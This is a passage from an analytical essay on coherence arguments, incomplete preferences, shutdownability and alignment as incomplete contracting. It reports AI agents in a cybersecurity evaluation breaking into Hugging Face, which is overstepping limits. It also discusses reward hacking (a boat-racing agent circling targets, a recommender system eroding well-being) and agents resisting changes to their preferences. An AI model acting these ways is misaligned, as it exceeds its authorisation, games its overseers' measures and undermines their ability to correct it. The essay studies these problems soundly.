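Suppose instead that an outcome is a snapshot of the world at one instant, and that each snapshot has a fixed value. Then the traveller has paid $150 to end up where she began. But this definition also rules out goals that seem reasonable. Someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. You couldn't tell from any one snapshot whether she succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may have vanished or been faked. Shah gave Ngo the similar example of a musician who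 wants to play a whole great song, and who wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing he had played the rest.

Another problem with snapshots is that nobody returns to exactly the same one. The traveller comes home older and with memories of San Jose. We ignore such differences because they seem unimportant to us, but an agent could care about them enormously without violating any axiom.

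So the circular trip counts as incoherent only if we sort outcomes by the features people think important and leave out goals that stretch over time. Ngo later lost confidence in his two definitions, though not in the broad argument. He would stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and talk instead about "goal-directedness", which is openly a matter of judgement. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about the robot and the three rooms avoids his objection only because it assumes that only the final room matters.

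### A trader with scruples

This freedom in choosing outcomes matters in practice because it allows for an agent that cares about how it gets results. For example, one automated trader might want only profit, while a second makes whatever trade the first would make if that trade is legal, and otherwise makes none.

| Day | Most profitable trade | Profit-seeker earns | Law-abiding trader earns |
|---|---|---|---|
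| Monday | Legal | $500 | $500 |
| Tuesday | Illegal | $4,000 | $0 |
| Wednesday | Legal | $300 | $300 |

Suppose the law-abiding trader's utility is 1 for each day it follows its rule and 0 for each day it does not. It then scores 3 out of 3 and satisfies every axiom, although an observer who counted only money would say it had wasted $4,000. Utility functions over histories can also include rules that depend on memory, such as never being the first to cheat a partner.

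An agent's preferences can also concern only a small part of the world. A chess program that evaluates only legal moves will not hack its opponent's computer, and such programs play far better than any human.

Whether anyone will build agents like the law-abiding trader depends on cost. Profit can be measured daily, while a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal, so it is easier to train an agent to make money than to obey the law. Developers could first train a profit-seeking agent, then train a second one to imitate it except where it breaks the law. That might roughly double the cost, which would be expensive but feasible. Companies also have reasons to pay, since an agent that breaks the law or deletes their files is a poor product. Those reasons may weaken once developers believe they are in a race, or once they give agents tasks too broad for anyone to check each step.

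Yudkowsky thinks this line of objection misses his argument. Training usually grades a system on results. A system with a strong preference for trading in circles, or for some exact sequence of actions, would get poor grades, and training would remove the preference. He cites an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He argues that agents with many arbitrary preferences about each local step would have been too disorganised to do this.

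His critics largely accept this and say it supports their point, because the claim that training produces agents that care about results, though plausible, is about training and doesn't follow from the axioms. One critic imagines a class of teenagers running a pretend stock market who don't care about winning and only want share prices to hit their favourite numbers. Nobody would take the easy profits this created. A defender replied that these pupils would soon run out of money, leaving prices to be set by whoever traded sensibly. That is right if someone in the class wants the money. The axioms don't determine how many AI systems will be like that person, or how completely.

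### Grace's reply

Grace agrees that coherence rules out no behaviour. She thinks Shah's critics and supporters often conclude too much from this, because a pressure can make some behaviour much more likely without making any behaviour impossible. Finding a utility function that fits what an agent does also doesn't show that the agent is coherent, because coherence depends on what is going on inside the agent.

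Grace describes an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It accepts an upgrade to $7 for extra morning classes, then a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for something worse than the original $5 membership. The assistant may just like accepting offers, in which case it has made no mistake. But if it wants the user to have a good membership and more money, and weighs the two differently from one offer to the next, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

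She compares this to two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is enjoying the view, and the other is arguing about whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but we expect the second to drive off sooner or later.

An agent that resolves conflicts among its preferences will probably end up with preferences close to its original ones. If it used to treat a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue ones, it will more likely settle on twelve than start to value one particular sequence of swaps. It will also waste less, and so pursue whatever it wants more effectively. Grace therefore expects greater coherence to bring more goal-directed behaviour in most cases. She does not know how strong the pressure towards coherence is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still choose inconsistently in Allais's gambles.

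Shah answers that the argument works if an agent already cares about something fairly simple, but then the agent had a goal from the start. Grace partly concedes this, saying that coherence arguments do not obviously apply to a creature without preferences.

Another reply is harder to dismiss because it applies even to agents that do have preferences. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, lists the conditions under which an agent will make its preferences coherent. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency and change its preferences, and the likely losses from the inconsistency must be large enough to matter. It must also see those losses as a reason to become coherent, and it is not clear why it would.

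An agent that is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2, will swap $2 for an apple and the apple for $1 without thinking it has done badly at either step. We say it has lost a dollar, but the agent could equally conclude that $1 and $2 are equally good, since each is as good as an apple. If it also thinks a loaf of bread is worth $2, the loaf is worth both one apple and two apples, and the same inconsistency spreads to everything with a price. The agent can then argue that it would be better off with more consistent preferences, or with less consistent ones. The pizza customer is in a similar position. Her lost cents are bad, but each one paid for a swap she welcomed, and her preferences don't determine which of these facts matters more.

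Grace leaves the matter open. People with slightly inconsistent preferences do not conclude that everything is equally good, and they seem to grow more consistent with time. An AI's owner can also reform it more directly. If you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball and your assistant buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, you will want to change the assistant, whatever it thinks of its own preferences. This pressure pushes the assistant towards its owner's preferences, so it makes the assistant coherent only as far as the owner is.

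### Bales on the three premises

Bales, whose paper Harris summarises, finds that none of the coherence argument's three premises holds as stated. For each premise, he also looks for a weaker claim that might hold.

To show that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid exploitation, we would need a money pump for every axiom, and Bales points out that nobody has one for continuity. An agent that refuses to accept any risk of some terrible outcome, however small, will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of it, another to avoid a 1% risk, and another to avoid a 0.001% risk. That may be foolish, but the agent gets something for each penny, so it has not suffered a sure loss. It is also hard to take advantage of such an agent. A stranger might promise it infinite value in return for £100, but the agent could ask whether he is lying and whether the £100 would do more good elsewhere. Thornley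 makes a similar complaint about completeness, though Bales suspects that a money pump for completeness does work when the aim is to predict behaviour.

One way to save the argument is to drop continuity and accept a looser model of the agent. Another is to keep continuity as an acknowledged simplification. Bales takes the second option seriously, and it seems to have the smaller drawback, because a looser model predicts even less.

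He has deeper doubts about whether advanced AI will avoid exploitation. Developers, market selection and AI systems that help to build other AI systems will all push AI towards competence. But company boards also face fierce competition, and many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when each member's preferences are consistent. Boards keep voting, presumably because circular preferences do them little harm or voting has other benefits. Some evidence also suggests that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do, perhaps because people's richer view of the world leaves more room for inconsistency.

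Even when someone wants to cheat an AI, immunity to money pumps helps less than it might seem, because that person can still lie to the AI, threaten it or use better knowledge of the stock market. The effort spent making the AI's preferences coherent could instead have gone into teaching it finance. An agent could make full coherence computationally feasible by describing the world more coarsely, but it would then miss details that matter.

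Bales adds a drawback that arises when the AI itself removes the inconsistency. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and is designing a successor without this cycle. The successor might prefer A to C and pay to get A. The original AI prefers C to A, so by its preferences the successor would be paying for a worse outcome. This is a good reply to Omohundro, who expected self-improving systems to repair such flaws routinely.

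The remaining claim is that competitive pressure may tend to bring AI systems closer to expected utility maximisation than they would otherwise be, especially in situations that come up often or where people are likely to exploit them.

Bales repeats Shah's point that we can't predict what an agent will do just from knowing that it maximises expected utility. We also need to know something about its utility function and its beliefs. We might learn some of this from current training methods, or we might argue that successful agents tend to have simple goals. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, values every win, whenever and wherever it happens. We can predict that an agent with a goal like this will seek resources and try to survive, but the prediction depends mostly on what we know about the goal.

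Bales still recommends using the theory, but alongside looser ideas about goals, game theory (for interactions between AI systems, people and institutions) and perhaps cognitive scientists' models of the human brain. He expects all of them to be partly wrong. That seems the right attitude, though it leaves open what to do when the models disagree.

### Small worlds

The economist Wim Naudé draws a more reassuring conclusion from the theory's limits in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* (2023). The paper starts from a warning by Savage, who thought his own theory suited only "small worlds". In a small world, such as a game of roulette, you can list in advance everything that might happen. In a large world, such as starting a company, you can't plan for some situations until you face them.

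Naudé argues that AI systems such as chatbots and search engines can work only in small worlds because designers build them on expected utility theory. He therefore considers alignment less urgent, and would call the remaining problems safety issues. He was writing about the narrow systems of 2023, and said that the alignment problem would arise if AI began to improve itself recursively.

General-purpose agents have since disproved the claim that the theory confines AI to small worlds. A single model now writes software, does research and operates a computer, often in situations that its developers never listed.

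The mistake is to infer how a system decides from how it learns. Naudé counts a neural network's loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, as a kind of utility function. Training on a fixed set of data may well be a small world. But the trained network can work on problems outside that data, and it need not choose its actions by listing every outcome and averaging. Savage's warning limits the theory, and machines can still operate where the theory works poorly. An economist who wants to model such an agent as a maximiser must then decide which outcomes to list, and so has the same freedom that let Shah find a utility function for a twitching robot.

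## The case for modelling agents with incomplete preferences

Shah showed that anything an agent does can be described as maximising some utility function, but no utility function can represent an agent's preferences if they are incomplete. If agents with incomplete preferences can avoid dominated strategies, the coherence argument fails, and developers can choose from more kinds of agent, including some that may be easier to shut down.

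### Gaps and ties

Thornley imagines a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone might have no preference between them. We can test whether she is indifferent by adding a dollar to the egg. If she were indifferent, she would now prefer the egg, just as she would prefer one of two pots of $10 if we added a dollar to it. But she may still have no preference. In that case she has a preferential gap, a lack of preference that remains after a small improvement to one of the options. A large improvement may still give her a preference. She would probably take the egg if it came with a million dollars.

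We can't treat a gap in her preferences as indifference. If we did, the album would be exactly as good to her as the egg, and also exactly as good as the egg plus a dollar. The extra dollar would then be worth nothing to her, but she wants it.

An agent has to pick something each time it chooses, but a series of choices can still show a gap in its preferences, even to an economist who equates preferences with choices. Suppose an agent choosing between an egg and another item picks the egg about half the time. If it is indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg will make it pick the egg every time. If it has a gap, it may still pick each of them some of the time.

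Forced choices can hide incomplete preferences. Developers often train language models by showing people two answers and asking which is better, without letting them reply that they cannot compare the two. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that a person who cannot compare the answers will look irrational to a system that learns from her choices, because she may choose one answer today and the other tomorrow. In the paper's model, an assistant always defers to a user it knows to be rational. If the user makes mistakes, it keeps deferring only if it also tracks its uncertainty about what she wants. Mistaking her incomplete preferences for errors can therefore give the assistant less reason to defer to her.

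### Sets of utility functions

In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), Robert Aumann wrote that completeness was the most questionable of the axioms. He thought all of them described people inaccurately, but he found this one hard to accept even as a standard of rationality. Some choices are so hypothetical that nobody will ever face them, and others are too complicated for anyone to have an honest view. A person might also prefer a cup of cocoa to a gamble with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, prefer the gamble when the chances are reversed, and decline to say exactly at what odds she would switch.

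The proof of the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem needs that exact point because it uses it as the utility of cocoa. Without completeness, there may be a whole range of chances at which she has no preference. Aumann found that much of the theory still holds. Some utility function still gives the higher number to whichever option she prefers, but a higher number no longer implies a preference. Aumann (1964) reported in a correction to *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* that one of his theorems was false as stated, though it held when a finite number of linear functions defined the preferences.

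Later theorists used many functions at once. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, credit the central result to Shapley and Baucells (1998) and to Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004). Take a finite set of outcomes and an agent with preferences over the lotteries on them. The preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and a slightly stronger form of continuity, and rank every lottery at least as high as itself, if and only if there is a set U of utility functions such that

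p ≿ q exactly when Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x) for every u in U.

The agent is indifferent between two lotteries, p and q, if every function in the set scores them equally. It strictly prefers p if every function scores p at least as high as q and some function scores it higher. If some functions score p higher and others score q higher, the agent has a gap between them. The set is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members. The preferences are complete exactly when a single function is enough to represent them.

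Aumann's drinker is a simple case. Suppose tea has a utility of 1 and coffee 0, and the set contains every function that gives cocoa a utility from 0.3 to 0.7. A gamble with a 25% chance of tea and a 75% chance of coffee has an expected utility of 0.25, so every function ranks cocoa above it. If the chance of tea is 75%, every function ranks the gamble above cocoa. At 50%, some functions rank the gamble higher and others rank cocoa higher, and this is still true at 55%. The drinker therefore has a preferential gap at 50%, because someone who was indifferent would prefer the gamble once the chance of tea rose.

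Danan and colleagues note that a set of functions can represent a person who may really be undecided, or one who has complete preferences that an observer has only partly identified. In the second case, the person has an exact switching point that nobody else knows. A set can also describe a group whose members disagree. Duarte (2026), in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe—Aumann Representation*, applies the same idea to quantum theory and warns that a condition on the agent's overall preferences may fail for individual functions in the set.

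### One swap too many

Suppose an assistant scores draft reports for thoroughness and clarity. It prefers one draft to another only if the first is at least as good on both counts and better on one.

| Draft | Thoroughness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 4 |
| A− | 3 | 1 |

The assistant prefers A to A−, but it has a preferential gap between A and B and another between B and A−. It starts with A. A colleague offers to swap A for B, and then B for A−. The assistant's preferences permit each swap, but if it makes both, it ends up with A− when it could have kept A.

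No fixed weighting of the two scores would lead the assistant to swap A for B and then B for A−. If thoroughness has a weight of w and clarity has a weight of 1 − w, A is worth 1 + 3w, B is worth 4 − 3w and A− is worth 1 + 2w. Swapping A for B makes sense only if w is at most 0.5, and swapping B for A− only if w is at least 0.6. The assistant ends up with A−, which is worse than A, because it can use a different weighting for each swap.

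The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump of this form in 1997, and Gustafsson discusses it too. It is weaker than the pump against circular preferences, because the pizza customer preferred every trade she made, whereas the assistant could have refused either swap without going against any preference.

### Thornley's policy

Thornley proposes a simple policy under which such an agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. Once the assistant has given up A for B, the policy rules out A−, so the assistant keeps B. It can still choose either A or B at the start.

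Thornley argues that the policy never makes the agent act against its preferences by taking an option it likes less than another available one, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance what it will be offered, and that it can work out what it would do later. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. Y is worse than X, so the policy leaves only Z. Taking Z goes against the agent's preferences only if Z is worse than Y. By transitivity, Z would then also be worse than X, so turning down X could only lead to something worse, and an agent that foresaw this would have taken X.

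Under the policy, the agent considers options it has passed up only to decide between options that its preferences leave open. Gustafsson would object to its considering them at all, but his complaint that resolute agents act against their preferences does not apply.

The agent does need a record of what it has turned down. An assistant that forgets everything between sessions could swap A for B on Monday and B for A− on Tuesday. Thornley would attribute the loss to its memory, not its preferences. Its developers would still want to prevent the loss, and giving it complete preferences is one way to do so.

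Thornley claims more broadly that no theorem shows that only expected utility maximisers avoid dominated strategies. He reviews the results that people usually cite. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Jeffrey are not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which show that someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss, do not constrain preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences within each world are already complete. Omohundro, according to Thornley, overlooks completeness by assuming that any ranking without cycles ranks every option.

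Gustafsson's money pumps come closer, but their conclusions are not theorems because they depend on assumptions about how agents choose. His pumps for the other axioms also assume completeness and may not work against an agent with gaps in its preferences. Thornley is right about what the theorems prove. That removes a reason to expect capable AI systems to have complete preferences, but it gives no reason to expect incomplete ones.

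### Markets and committees

Some familiar systems seem to have incomplete preferences. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes a committee that must agree unanimously before it changes its pizza. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, so the committee will not swap either pizza for the other, but nobody can pump money out of it. More generally, if there are finitely many options and the preferences contain no cycles, some committee of utility maximisers with vetoes will reproduce them. The minimum number of members depends on the preferences. Wentworth thought that people, who seem to have competing wants, might also behave more like committees than like single maximisers.

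Financial markets were his main example. Suppose Alice and Bob trade peppers and mushrooms. Alice cares more about peppers and ranks her holdings by p²m, where p and m are the numbers of crates of peppers and mushrooms a trader owns. Bob cares more about mushrooms and ranks his by pm². Together they own six crates of peppers and two of mushrooms. An outsider offers four crates of peppers for one of mushrooms.

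| Who owns nearly everything | Score before | Score after | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 6² × 2 = 72 | 10² × 1 = 100 | Accept |
| Bob | 6 × 2² = 24 | 10 × 1² = 10 | Refuse |

The market's total holdings are the same in both cases, but its answer depends on who owns what, so no utility function over those totals can explain both answers.

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, replied that this example uses the wrong outcomes. A market can have consistent preferences over who gets which goods, even if they look inconsistent to someone who only counts crates. Wentworth answered that this still leaves gaps in the market's preferences. Suppose one offer would take a pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms, and another would give Alice three peppers and take two mushrooms from Bob. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second, although accepting both would leave Alice with two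 more peppers and Bob with as many mushrooms as before.

Soares thought that sensible traders would not let this happen. They would accept both offers, and Alice would give Bob a pepper, leaving each of them one pepper better off. Even without side payments, if a coin toss will decide whether Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1 or the other way round, both should promise in advance to accept either result. Their utility functions alone do not determine how to share such gains, so the traders also need some idea of what is fair.

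Wentworth's market is efficient in the weak sense that nobody can pump money out of it, but it passes up free gains. Soares expects highly capable systems not to pass them up. Wentworth partly conceded the point but insisted that many real systems, from bacteria to present-day markets, achieve only the weaker kind of efficiency. Soares agreed that this describes those systems, but he did not think one could infer much from it about advanced AI.

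### Contracting the gaps away

In *Why Not Subagents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) turned Soares's reply into a general argument against incomplete preferences. In their example, John and David share a pizza, and each can veto a change of topping. Both like sausage best and cheese least. From best to worst, John ranks the other toppings pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy, while David ranks them anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom. So both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John vetoes it, and they never get the chance to swap anchovy for pepperoni.

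They could sign a contract in which John stops vetoing swaps from mushroom to anchovy and David stops vetoing swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. This might be unfair if one kind of offer is more common. Suppose that over many evenings John's concession would turn ten mushroom pizzas into anchovy, while David's would turn twenty anchovy pizzas into pepperoni. They can let a coin toss decide whether David's concession applies. On average they eat as much anchovy as before, and ten mushroom pizzas have become pepperoni. Both gain, and the pair now has complete preferences.

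Pepperoni, mushroom and anchovy follow the same pattern as drafts A, A− and B, with one option preferred to another and a third that has a gap with both. Wentworth and Lorell argue that wherever this pattern occurs, a randomised contract of this kind can replace some worse outcomes with better ones. Without the pattern, missing preferences behave like ties and a utility function can represent the agent's preferences. They conclude that a system with gaps has a reason to commit itself to more complete preferences, and that training or a designer might do this for it. They also ask economists who deny that a market acts like a single maximiser why nobody has got rich by arranging such contracts.

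They acknowledge several weak points in the argument. John and David ignore the future when they consider a swap but think ahead when they sign the contract. A pizza might also be valuable because of what they can later exchange it for, and that value changes with time and information. If John and David disagree about which offers are likely, they may find no probabilities that suit them both, although bets between them might help.

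Thornley replies that the loss comes from the veto, not from the gaps in the agent's preferences. He suggests another rule, Caprice, under which an agent rejects any sequence of trades if another available sequence does at least as well by all its utility functions and better by at least one, and chooses arbitrarily among the rest. An agent that follows Caprice and foresees both offers won't stop at mushroom, because it can trade through anchovy to pepperoni, so a contract would gain it nothing. An agent that doesn't foresee the second offer won't know that it has missed anything, so it has no reason to change its preferences. Thornley accepts that a designer with more foresight might still change them.

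Wentworth objected that real agents rarely know which offers will come. Suppose the assistant holds A− and can swap it for B, after which there is a 50% chance that someone will offer A for B. If it plans to accept that offer, swapping gives it an even chance of ending up with A or B, with an average score of 2.5 for both thoroughness and clarity. A− scores 3 for thoroughness and 1 for clarity, so there is a gap between keeping it and swapping, and Caprice lets the assistant keep A−. One critic thought this was a mistake, because the swap could never leave the assistant with something worse than A− and might leave it with something better.

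Thornley replied that the principle behind this criticism implies a circular ranking. Suppose A+ and B+ are slightly better versions of A and B, A− and B− are slightly worse versions, and every version of A has a gap with every version of B. On the critic's principle, B is better than a coin flip between B− and A+, which is better than A, which is better than a coin flip between A− and B+, which is better than B. That seems a strong reason to reject the principle, even though the principle looks obvious when applied to a single case.

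How gaps should extend to gambles is still unsettled. Suppose B− scores 1 and 3. The first gamble gives A on heads and B on tails, and the second gives B− on heads and A− on tails. One might think either gamble acceptable because there is a gap between the two results whichever way the coin lands. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that in such cases a rational agent must prefer the first, because it gives equal chances of A and B while the second gives the same chances of worse versions of them. The theorem on sets of utility functions implies the same preference here, since the first gamble averages 2.5 on both scores and the second averages 2.

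### Petersen's theorems

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) set out to prove that an agent with incomplete preferences need never follow a dominated strategy. He calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never require it to accept a sure loss. He calls it opportunistic if it also never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain when its preferences merely permit doing so.

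Petersen builds his rule on one from *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley 2015). Under Bradley's rule, the agent sets aside any plan that is worse than another, and any plan it considers exactly as good as one it has set aside. Petersen's addition, which he calls Dynamic Strong Maximality, is that the agent then picks any remaining plan that was not worse than another such plan earlier on. When the assistant holds B and could have A− instead, neither is worse than the other, but A− was worse than A at the start, so the assistant keeps B.

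The preferences do not even have to be transitive. They need only contain no circle with a strict preference in it. Even an agent that never looks ahead is then unexploitable when it faces no uncertainty, since no chain of acceptable trades can end with something it strictly disprefers to what it had, unless it had other choices on the way. To be opportunistic it has to plan, and Petersen considers three ways of doing so:

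- A naive agent picks an acceptable plan and reconsiders at every step. It avoids dominated plans when there is no uncertainty, and also under uncertainty if the chance of each event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.
- A sophisticated agent reasons backwards from the end. Bradley's rule alone does not protect it, but Petersen's does, even when the chances depend on its later plans.
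- A resolute agent picks a plan and sticks to it, so it never carries out a plan that was dominated at the start.

These results show that gaps need not lead to dominated strategies. They don't settle whether an agent that follows the rule would gradually come to behave as if it had no gaps. Petersen uses the term trammelling for this process, in which repeated choices shrink the set of permissible options.

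He argues that there is no trammelling if the agent knows what choices lie ahead, or is uncertain about them but has considered every possibility. In both cases the agent chooses a plan for every situation that might arise, and it could have chosen any plan that was permissible at the start. He and Eric Chen compare the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare hay with water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could equally have gone to the water.

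This argument does not cover possibilities that never occurred to the agent. Suppose the agent thinks it is making a final choice between A and B, takes B, and then discovers that it can swap B for A−. The rule forbids the swap because the agent could have had A. It has to keep B despite the gap between B and A−, so some trammelling has occurred. Petersen proves that this cannot happen if the agent discovers new choices but no new options. His results for unawareness also exclude chance events, which he leaves for later work.

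If new options do appear, trammelling has a limit. Suppose the options fall into classes, and are all comparable within a class but never across classes. Then the agent always chooses arbitrarily between at least as many options as there are classes. For example, if the options are eggs, albums and paintings, each with some sum of money, the best egg, the best album and the best painting would all remain permissible however many choices the agent faced.

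The condition is stricter than it looks. The person who would accept the egg if it came with a million dollars can compare that package with both the album and the egg alone, but she cannot compare the egg alone with the album. Her options therefore do not fall into separate classes, so the limit does not apply. The same is true of an assistant that might receive a draft scoring 5 on both counts. The guarantee covers only gaps that no improvement can close, and ordinary gaps can be closed. Petersen has a more general result that covers ordinary gaps. It shows that choice stays arbitrary between options that have gaps with one another if no option at all is better than any of them.

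### Does following a plan complete the preferences?

Wentworth thinks Petersen's definition of trammelling misses the problem. In his view, all the trammelling happens before the first move, when the agent picks a plan, and from then on the agent acts as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. People affected by the agent's behaviour care about what it does, and knowing that another plan was permissible helps them little.

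Petersen answers that a single choice does not reveal a preference. An agent that can have A, A− or B may take B today and A tomorrow, which it would not do if it preferred B to A. It is not indifferent between A and B either. Offered only A− and B, it might take either. If it were indifferent within both pairs, it would have to be indifferent between A and A−, but it never takes A− when A is available.

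Wentworth is right about a single run, in which an assistant that swaps A for B and then stops behaves exactly like one with complete preferences that gives thoroughness a weight of 0.4. Petersen is right about how the agent would choose in other situations, and the small-improvement test can tell the two assistants apart. For some purposes only the single run matters, so a designer who relies on gaps in an agent's preferences has to say which behaviour those gaps should produce, and in which situations.

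A more serious problem, which Thornley raises himself, is whether the gaps will last. Agents usually have a reason to protect their preferences, as Omohundro's chess robot did when its designers wanted it to value checkers. But if someone modifies the assistant to prefer A to B, it will then choose A over B, and its old preferences give it no reason to object to the change. Thornley suggests training an agent to value its current pattern of preferences, though he would not want to rely on that. He also mentions an argument that closing one gap leads to choices elsewhere that the agent would now reject, but the short version he had read did not convince him.

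Critics add that for any capable agent with preferential gaps, a developer could build an equally capable agent with complete preferences, and that the complete agent would often be simpler. Petersen's theorems are compatible with this, because they show only that an agent can keep its gaps without following dominated strategies. They don't show that training will produce such an agent or leave it unchanged.

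## The case for treating alignment as an incomplete contract

An agent can have consistent preferences, with or without gaps, and still want the wrong things. Developers shape what an AI system does partly with a reward function, a rule that scores its behaviour during training. On one view, this rule resembles an employment contract because it can't list everything that matters to the people who wrote it, and the agent follows what is listed.

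OpenAI once trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming that a boat that scored well would also finish the race. Instead, the system scored more by circling the same few targets and never finished. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) call such mistakes "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They think AI researchers can learn from economists, who have studied the same problem in human contracts for decades.

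### Why contracts have gaps

A complete contract would set the agent's reward for every action in every situation, and a court or another authority would enforce it, so the agent would do best by doing exactly what the principal wanted. In practice, people can rarely write one. Suppose a shop promises a farmer $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday. The shop does not mean to pay for rotten peas, and the farmer does not mean to promise delivery even if a hurricane destroys the crop, but neither exception is written into the contract.

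Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give several reasons for such gaps, and most of them apply to reward functions too. People fail to foresee some situations, or decide that trying to foresee more is not worth the time. They may also care about something no court could check, such as how carefully someone worked. AI designers have a similar difficulty when they know what they want but don't know how to turn it into a reward a system can learn from. People also leave some gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later, as developers do when they release a system and plan to correct its reward after watching it work.

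Economists therefore ask which incomplete contract is best. One answer is to give ownership, the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open, to the party whose unwritten decisions matter more, because this gives the two parties the largest combined gain. For example, the owner of a taxi can't see how hard her driver looks for fares. If she rents him the taxi for $100 a day and lets him keep the fares, she doesn't need to monitor him, because he bears the loss of every fare he misses. Economists call this selling the firm to the agent.

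The equivalent for an AI system would be a reward that includes everything people value. Designers use simpler rewards because they don't know how to write that one, so the economists' neatest solution restates the problem. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest a partial version. A company that trains a system to label photographs could also reward it for wider results, such as whether the network grows and whether the labels bring bad publicity.

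### The cost of rewarding only one task

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that a strong reward for one part of a job can lead people to do the job worse overall. A school that pays teachers by test scores, for example, encourages them to spend less time on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure.

Suppose an agent has 10 hours to divide between two tasks, and the principal can measure only the first. Each task is worth the square root of the hours the agent spends on it, so the first hour on a task is worth much more than the tenth. On a fixed salary, the agent has no reason to favour either task and spends 5 hours on each. If the principal pays for the measured task, the agent spends all 10 hours on it.

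| Pay | Hours on measured task | Hours on unmeasured task | Value to the principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary | 5 | 5 | √5 + √5 = 4.47 |
| Bonus for the measured task | 10 | 0 | √10 = 3.16 |

The bonus reduces the value to the principal by almost 30%, not counting the bonus itself. The agent might also work longer to earn it, but that helps surprisingly little. Because every hour goes into the measured task, the agent would have to work 20 hours to bring the value back to 4.47.

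A weak bonus or none can therefore be better, even for work that is easy to measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to self-driving cars. Designers can reward a car for a fast trip without speeding or crashing, but they would struggle to reward it for accommodating other drivers. If they reward fast trips as strongly as they can, the car may accommodate other drivers less.

All this assumes that the tasks compete for the agent's time. As *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) notes, tasks can also be complements, so that effort on one makes the other easier. A programmer who earns a bonus for well-tested code may also write clearer code, because clear code is easier to test.

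Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI. They assume that a system responds partly to what its designers measure and partly to what the designers want. The alignment gap is the share of the response that goes to the measure. With a gap of one half, the agent in the example would give the measured task full weight and the unmeasured task half weight, so it would spend 8 hours on the first and 2 on the second, for a value of 4.24. They prove that with any gap above zero, an agent puts too little effort into what nobody measures. From this they conclude that reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers intended, will persist whatever training method developers use.

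The theorem takes the gap as given, so we can't use it to predict how bad the problem will be. With a gap of a tenth, the agent would spend about 5.5 hours on one task and 4.5 on the other, and the principal would lose almost nothing. Some training methods may shrink the gap much more than others.

Wang and Huang also argue that reward hacking gets worse without limit as agents gain tools, because any two tools can go wrong together. Ten tools make 45 pairs, so designers have 55 tools and pairs to check. With 100 tools, there are 4,950 pairs and the total rises to 5,050. If designers can run five checks per tool, they can cover 50 of the 55 but only 500 of the 5,050.

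Coverage falls in this model, but the damage doesn't necessarily keep growing. Suppose all these things matter equally, the value of each is again the square root of the effort spent on it, and the alignment gap is one half. The principal then loses about 1% of the value to misdirected effort with 10 tools, 3.5% with 100 and 0.5% with 1,000. With 1,000 tools, the checks cover so little that they barely affect how the agent divides its effort. The loss would keep growing only if something else changed, such as designers attaching larger rewards to each check.

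### Rewards that leave something out

The worst the agent in the 10-hour example can do is neglect a task. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask what happens when a powerful system keeps pursuing a reward that omits something people value, and the system can use up that thing to get more of what the reward includes.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four scores can't add up to more than 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. If the system starts with high diversity and well-being, it might develop like this:

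| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The reward works well at first, so the designers might conclude that they chose it correctly. But the system has no incentive to stop midway, and it ends up doing more harm than good.

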